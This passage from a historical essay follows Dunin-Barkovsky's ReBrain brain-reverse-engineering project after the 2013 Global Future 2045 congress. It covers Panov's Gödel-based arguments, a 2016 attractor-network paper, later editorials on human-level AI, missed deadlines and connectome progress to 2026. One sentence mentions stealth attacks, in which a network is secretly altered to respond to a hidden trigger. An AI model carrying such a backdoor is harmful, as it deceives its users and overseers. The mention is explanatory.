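ReBrain might still be viable even if Hameroff were right. Penrose told the congress that the brain does a lot of computing, most of it unconscious. The cerebellum works mostly outside awareness, and Dunin-Barkovsky's stated aim was artificial general intelligence. It would be a bigger problem for Itskov if Hameroff were right, because Itskov wanted people to go on having experiences in their new bodies.

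### Panov and the limits of digital computers

Alexander Panov argued that ordinary digital computers cannot simulate the brain, however powerful they are. Dunin-Barkovsky already knew at least part of this argument. Panov had given a seminar at the Institute of Philosophy on 24 April 2013, two months before the New York congress. The announcement lists Dunin-Barkovsky as one of two official opponents, but his reply is not on record.

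At the seminar Panov criticised Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed, which multiplies the number of synapses by how often each can switch:

10¹⁴ synapses × 100 per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The Sequoia supercomputer could already reach that speed in 2012. Panov objected that the estimate leaves out what happens inside neurons. Single-celled organisms behave in complex ways without neurons, and an isolated crayfish neuron shows a kind of memory. If the walls of microtubules act as switches, he estimated, one neuron might perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 10¹¹ neurons would perform 10²⁶. ReBrain would then need hardware ten billion times as fast as the original estimate required.

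That number is an estimate of what microtubules could do if they were computers, and Panov admitted that the whole question was unclear. The more modest claim that processes inside neurons matter is well founded. Dunin-Barkovsky could hardly have denied it, since his own model of breathing depended on calcium released inside the cells.

Panov's argument about the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was stronger. Neuroscientists already had its complete connectome, and computers were more than fast enough to simulate its 302 neurons, yet nobody had produced a satisfactory model. He thought this was mainly because nobody fully understood how this simple nervous system worked. This supports Dunin-Barkovsky's view that understanding has to come first, but it makes his timetable look much less realistic.

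In New York Panov relied on what he calls Penrose's theorem, an argument that starts from Kurt Gödel's work in logic:

1. Suppose that some algorithm *F* can prove exactly what human mathematicians can prove.
2. If *F* is consistent, there is a true statement *G* that *F* cannot prove.
3. Human mathematicians can see that *G* is true.
4. So they can do something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

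The problem is in step 3. Mathematicians can see that *G* is true only if they know that *F* is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about an algorithm as complicated as a human brain. Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it for this or a related reason. In slides from 2018, Panov still called it a "no-go" theorem for AI on classical computers.

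He also told the congress that quantum computers could, in principle, simulate the brain completely. This conflicts with the theorem. A digital computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory, so an argument that rules out every algorithm rules out both. Penrose avoids the problem by supposing that the brain uses physics beyond today's quantum theory, whereas Panov thought ordinary quantum physics might be enough.

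A weaker version of Panov's claim is consistent. If the brain were a large quantum computer, digital machines could not keep up with it in practice, because simulating *n* quantum bits can mean keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Panov's evidence was that some large molecules, such as dyes, hold linked quantum states at room temperature. This answers the objection that brains are too warm for such states, but it doesn't show that brains use them to compute.

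### ReBrain beside the other speakers

Koene and Tuchina write that more than 250 journalists came to the congress. They paid most attention to the robots and the famous names. Sterling (2013), an editor at a biotechnology magazine, led with the android that Hiroshi Ishiguro had built in his own likeness. Dillow and Krasnove (2013), in *This is what the world will look like In 2045*, opened with the geneticist George Church. The summary in The Robot Report's *Global Future 2045 conference takes a hard look at today* picks out Itskov, Kurzweil and the futurist James Martin. Robohub's *Global Future 2045 takes a hard look at today* criticizes the media for headlining androids and immortality instead of Itskov's purpose, which was to raise concern about where science was heading.

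Dambrot wrote the most detailed independent account of the congress, in two long parts, but mentioned neither ReBrain nor Dunin-Barkovsky. He called Berger's talk the most groundbreaking and noted that it received a standing ovation. He described Kurzweil's talk as focused on reverse engineering the brain, which was also ReBrain's subject. He left out Minsky, Panov and Dubrovsky too, so the omission isn't necessarily a judgement on the project. However, the first part included several paragraphs about a robot whose makers had missed their slot on the programme.

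Koene's treatment is more revealing, because he knew the project and worked for its sponsor. The Russian reviews cover ReBrain among the other talks on modelling the brain. In his English review, Koene explained the route to emulation speaker by speaker without mentioning Dunin-Barkovsky. He gave ReBrain one sentence near the end, just before the talks on quantum consciousness.

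## After 2013: published models, passed deadlines and his writing on human-level AI

Dunin-Barkovsky's schedule called for a scheme of the whole brain by the end of 2015. The fullest result he and his colleagues are known to have published, *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing*, appeared on 5 January 2016 and described networks of a few hundred simulated neurons. In it, Solovyeva, Karandashev and colleagues (2016) asked how a brain could have working attractor networks before it had learned anything. The first of the four authors was Ksenia Solovyeva, who had presented ReBrain with Dunin-Barkovsky in New York, and he was the last.

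### An attractor network wired by markers

A Hopfield network gets its stable patterns from experience, but experiments on slices of cortex suggest that many connections are inborn. The team therefore assumed that developing neurons carry molecular markers of various classes, and that two neurons excite each other if they share a marker class. The team did not identify any real molecules that act as such markers.

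Suppose that a network has *N* = 1,000 neurons and *M* = 200 classes of marker, with *L* = 20 markers in each class. If chance distributes the markers evenly, each neuron gets

*ML*/*N* = 200 × 20 / 1,000 = 4 markers,

all of different classes. When the 20 neurons that share one class are active, each of them receives 19 inputs from the others. A neuron outside the class may also have links to a few of the 20 through its own markers, but on average it receives only one or two inputs. If a neuron needs 10 inputs to fire, the 20 keep one another active and the rest stay silent, so the pattern is stable.

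The network can also repair a damaged pattern. If only 12 of the 20 neurons are active at first, each active neuron receives 11 inputs and each of the eight inactive ones receives 12, so all 20 fire at the next step.

Adding classes creates more links between groups, and eventually the patterns interfere. In the team's simulations, which let only the *L* most strongly excited neurons fire, this happened at about (*N*/*L*)² classes. For the network above, that would be 2,500 patterns. An ordinary Hopfield network of the same size stores about 140, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because each Hopfield pattern usually involves half the neurons.

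Inborn wiring gives the network stable patterns, but they have no meaning until the network learns which input should lead to which pattern. The team tested this with 300 neurons and 100 patterns. Before training, the network magnified errors in its input, because a little noise could lead it to the wrong pattern. After training, it settled into the right one with up to 50 per cent noise, while a set of unconnected neurons had no such tolerance.

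That comparison may overstate the attractor network's advantage. The training rule changed a neuron's input connections only if the neuron switched on or off while the network was settling. Unconnected neurons don't go through this settling, so under the rule as described they would never have learned anything. A fairer comparison would have been with a network trained by a method that suited it.

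The second kind of network represents a quantity that varies continuously, such as the direction an animal's head is facing. Its markers form a ring. Neurons with nearby markers excite each other and all other pairs inhibit each other, so activity gathers in a "bump" of neighbours. In one simulation, Solovyeva and colleagues distributed 900 markers among 300 neurons and made the neurons tire as they fired, which pushed the bump along the ring. The bump passed through 900 stable states, three for every neuron, and returned to its starting point after 1,225 time steps. With six markers per neuron it still visited every state in order, but with seven or eight it jumped between distant parts of the ring.

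The team also showed that such a ring can learn to represent a direction. After training, 1,000 successive angles activated successive states, with some distortion. The bump also moved round a ring of 600 neurons modelled more realistically, which build up charge, fire and reset.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported something similar in the fruit fly's brain, a bump of activity that moves around a ring as the fly turns. But the fly's ring is laid out in physical space, so neurons could simply connect to their neighbours, as the Japanese theorist Shun-ichi Amari had proposed in 1977. The discovery supports ring attractors in general but not the scattered markers, for which the 2016 paper offers no evidence from animals.

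The team modelled only a few hundred neurons, while the human brain has 86 billion, but the model's narrow scope is probably a bigger problem than its size. The team showed how a circuit could hold a value, which is only a small part of what a scheme of the brain would have to cover. They hoped that the brain uses fewer than 1,000 circuit principles, which researchers could discover one by one, and counted these attractors among them. Even on that optimistic view, hundreds might remain undiscovered. They wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before anyone could apply such knowledge in artificial minds.

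There is no evidence that the movement paid for this work. The acknowledgements credit a grant to Dunin-Barkovsky from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state funder, and do not mention the Initiative. The grant's number suggests that it dates from 2013, the year Koene described the Initiative's support as "early funding". But the research continues ReBrain's programme. The team cited his 2011 abstract on brain reverse engineering and linked to a copy on the movement's website.

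### From the brain's principles to deep learning

By then Dunin-Barkovsky was also working on deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. dblp lists a 2017 article by him and five colleagues on an approximate version of backpropagation for memristors, electronic components whose resistance can store the strength of a connection.

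In *Review of State-of-the-Art in Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Shakirov, Solovyeva and Dunin-Barkowski compared existing systems with human abilities to see what was still missing. One of their measures was perplexity, which is how uncertain a predictor is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 20 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. They compared the progress of language models with an estimate of human performance derived from Claude Shannon's work. Perplexity was a good choice because predicting the next word became the basic training task of the most successful AI systems.

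In the same year he and Solovyeva published a five-page conference paper, "Pavlov principle and brain reverse engineering". O. Kolesnichenko, Shakirov and others quote Dunin-Barkovsky's principle in a 2019 Russian article on AI in medicine, where they also call him the scientific head of an AI project called iPavlov. In their wording, a network will come to work without errors if each connection changes gradually according to signals available at that connection. In symbols, the change in the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

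Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ, *e*),

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activities of the two neurons and *e* is the part of the error signal that reaches the connection. Marr's cerebellum, in Albus's version, fits this description, with the climbing fibre delivering *e*.

As quoted, the principle is too strong. A single layer of simple threshold neurons can satisfy the condition but never learn to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is active, because no choice of connection strengths produces that behaviour. The original paper may have included qualifications that the quotation omits. The principle also doesn't explain how a useful error signal reaches each connection in a deep network. Backpropagation solves this problem in computers, but neuroscientists have not solved it for the brain.

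Dunin-Barkovsky thought this gap was closing. A 2019 paper he wrote with Shakirov pointed to work by Timothy Lillicrap and others showing that deep networks can learn without exact backpropagation. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that deep learning is what makes both natural and artificial neural systems smart, though they admitted that neither experiments nor theory had firmly proved it.

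If deep learning works in all animals, something else must explain why humans are so much more intelligent. They attributed the difference to language, which Pavlov had called the second signal system. They estimated that a human brain has only two or three times the computing power of a comparable animal's. But language links many brains and lets people store knowledge outside them. A machine would therefore need fluent language as well as deep learning.

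They planned to build an "Adaptive Integrator of Artificial Intelligence Competences", a computer with cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Its builders would take modules for vision, speech and other skills from the software site GitHub. Another module would learn from human operators, who would correct the machine whenever it did not behave like a person. The system would keep a lifelong record of its inputs and outputs, and robots could share their experience as people share textbooks.

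Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov argued for this plan by analogy with image recognition. Programmers had once tried to list the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, but deep learning succeeded when researchers gave networks labelled pictures instead. Likewise, they argued, nobody needs a definition of general intelligence or a list of its components if human teachers can recognise it. They objected that other researchers' step-by-step roadmaps relied on endless lists of human abilities, and that nobody could show that completing them would lead to the goal.

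The analogy is imperfect because a label tells a network exactly what is in a picture, while a teacher who tells a robot that its behaviour is unintelligent gives it little information about what to do instead. The network that made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition also learned from more than a million labelled pictures, and human operators would take a very long time to provide that many corrections.

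The plan was also a large departure from ReBrain. In 2012 Dunin-Barkovsky had set out to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. The 2019 proposal was to assemble existing software and use training to produce the functions its builders didn't understand. It no longer depended on first working out a scheme of the brain, though he could still regard it as brain-inspired because he now believed that deep learning had captured the brain's main mechanism.

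### His two editorials on strong AI

Dunin-Barkowski's *Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI* (2020) introduced a collection of four journal articles. In it he wrote that the era of strong AI was "imminent", and named four directions that might lead to it:

- Researchers could scale up general learning methods. He cited Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that such methods beat hand-built knowledge as computing power grows, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.
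- They could combine AI with new mathematical tools, as the mathematician Alexander Gorban was doing.
- They could find the brain's own counterpart of backpropagation and use it to speed up learning.
- They could assemble existing components and have people teach the system continuously, as he and Shakirov had proposed.

Only the third direction involves studying the brain. He ended by calling the prospects "uncertain" while seeing a chance of success soon, a more cautious view than the word "imminent" suggests.

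AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has mainly followed the first direction. The leading systems are large neural networks that companies train with backpropagation, using far more data and computing power than GPT-3 had. Some of the progress resembles the fourth direction. Developers use human judgements to shape their models' behaviour and connect the models to search engines and other software, and language has proved as central as he and Shakirov expected. But most of a model's abilities come from training on a vast scale, and its operators don't usually retrain it as they work. The new mathematics and the search for backpropagation in the brain have contributed much less.

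His optimism had faded somewhat by the time of the second editorial. In *Toward and beyond human-level AI, volume II*, Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban (2023) called modern AI systems "specialized gadgets" and wrote that it was unclear what could be done to achieve general intelligence. The editorial came out on 6 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A single model that can write essays, translate and program is hard to describe as a specialised gadget, so the description dated quickly and has held up less well than the judgement of 2020.

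The two men wanted much more study of natural intelligence. They cited an appeal by prominent AI researchers and neuroscientists, and recommended re-examining glial cells and neglected ideas about the cerebellum. They thought slow learning was one of the main obstacles, because people can often learn from one or a few examples. Gorban and his colleagues explained mathematically how this is possible. In spaces with very many dimensions, a simple boundary can usually separate one new point from many old ones, so a system can sometimes learn a new case without disturbing the rest.

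They also wrote, in a single sentence, that the safety of AI systems should have priority "without any doubts". The work they cited concerns stealth attacks, in which someone secretly alters a network so that it gives a chosen response to a trigger but otherwise behaves normally. They were evidently thinking at least partly of sabotage. The editorial doesn't discuss whether humans could lose control of a very capable system, although the 2018 review had covered arguments about AI's risks and benefits more generally.

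### What became of the ReBrain dates

No scheme of the brain appeared by the end of 2015 or in January 2016, the date given in Dunin-Barkovsky's seminar abstract. The attractor paper came out that month, and its remark about a long way to go suggests that he did not have a finished but unpublished scheme. There is also no sign of the "basic set of data" for a prototype that was promised by 2016 in the New York report.

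The full-scale working model due by 2021 did not appear either. The first editorial came out three weeks before that year began and mentions neither the model nor ReBrain. Two years later, Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban wrote that theorists and experimenters still disagreed about "even the crude details" of how the cerebellum's circuit works. This disagreement also casts doubt on the New York report's claim that the main principles of the cerebellum had been formulated by June 2013. The group may well have formulated some, but other researchers had not accepted them.

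He is not known to have explained the missed dates in print. The simplest explanation is that the project could not discover the brain's principles on a fixed schedule, and having less money than planned would have made this harder.

### Brain maps and emulations by 2026

Researchers who mapped brains made more visible progress over the same years. Their largest connectomes and samples compare as follows:

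| Brain or sample | Published | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 neurons, 548,000 synapses |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons, 50 million synapses |
| Human, a cubic millimetre of cortex | 2024 | About 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of cortex | 2025 | About 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses |

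In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons. The mouse sample is especially useful for system identification because the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal before slicing the tissue.

A cubic millimetre is about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a person's. The images of the human sample took up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, a whole human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need

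1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.7 zettabytes,

which is roughly four million times the 400 terabytes needed to store one number for each connection.

The fly is the best test so far of whether a map of the brain's connections is enough for an emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the adult connectome using simple build-up-and-fire neurons like those in the 2016 attractor paper. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Like Berger's chip, the model worked without a general theory of the brain. But its connections do not change with experience, and it leaves out most of the chemistry that alters a fly's behaviour from hour to hour, so it is far from a complete emulation. Koene's forecast that starting a project to emulate the fly would be feasible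 by 2018 has held up well, since a team published electron microscope images of the entire adult brain that year.

Simulations of mammal brains have become large, but they don't copy any individual's brain. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from data on many animals, so it represents a typical mouse cortex rather than one mouse's memories. Nobody has mapped every connection in a mouse or human brain.

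### The 2045 Initiative after the congresses

The New York congress appears to have been the Initiative's last. Itskov appeared in a 2016 BBC documentary about his plans, and his 2017 article defending the movement against its critics is the latest dated activity on record. It is unclear whether the Initiative still employs anyone or funds any research.

The Initiative's first two deadlines have passed. Stage A, a robot controlled by thought, was due by 2020. People with paralysis had already moved robotic arms through brain implants in 2012, in work the Initiative did not lead, but nobody sells a complete robot body that works this way. Stage B was to keep a human brain alive in a robot by 2025, which no one has done. Stage C, an artificial brain, is due by 2035. Shortly before the New York congress, George Church, one of its speakers, told *The New York Times* that many dots in Itskov's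 plans weren't connected and that it was "not a real road map".
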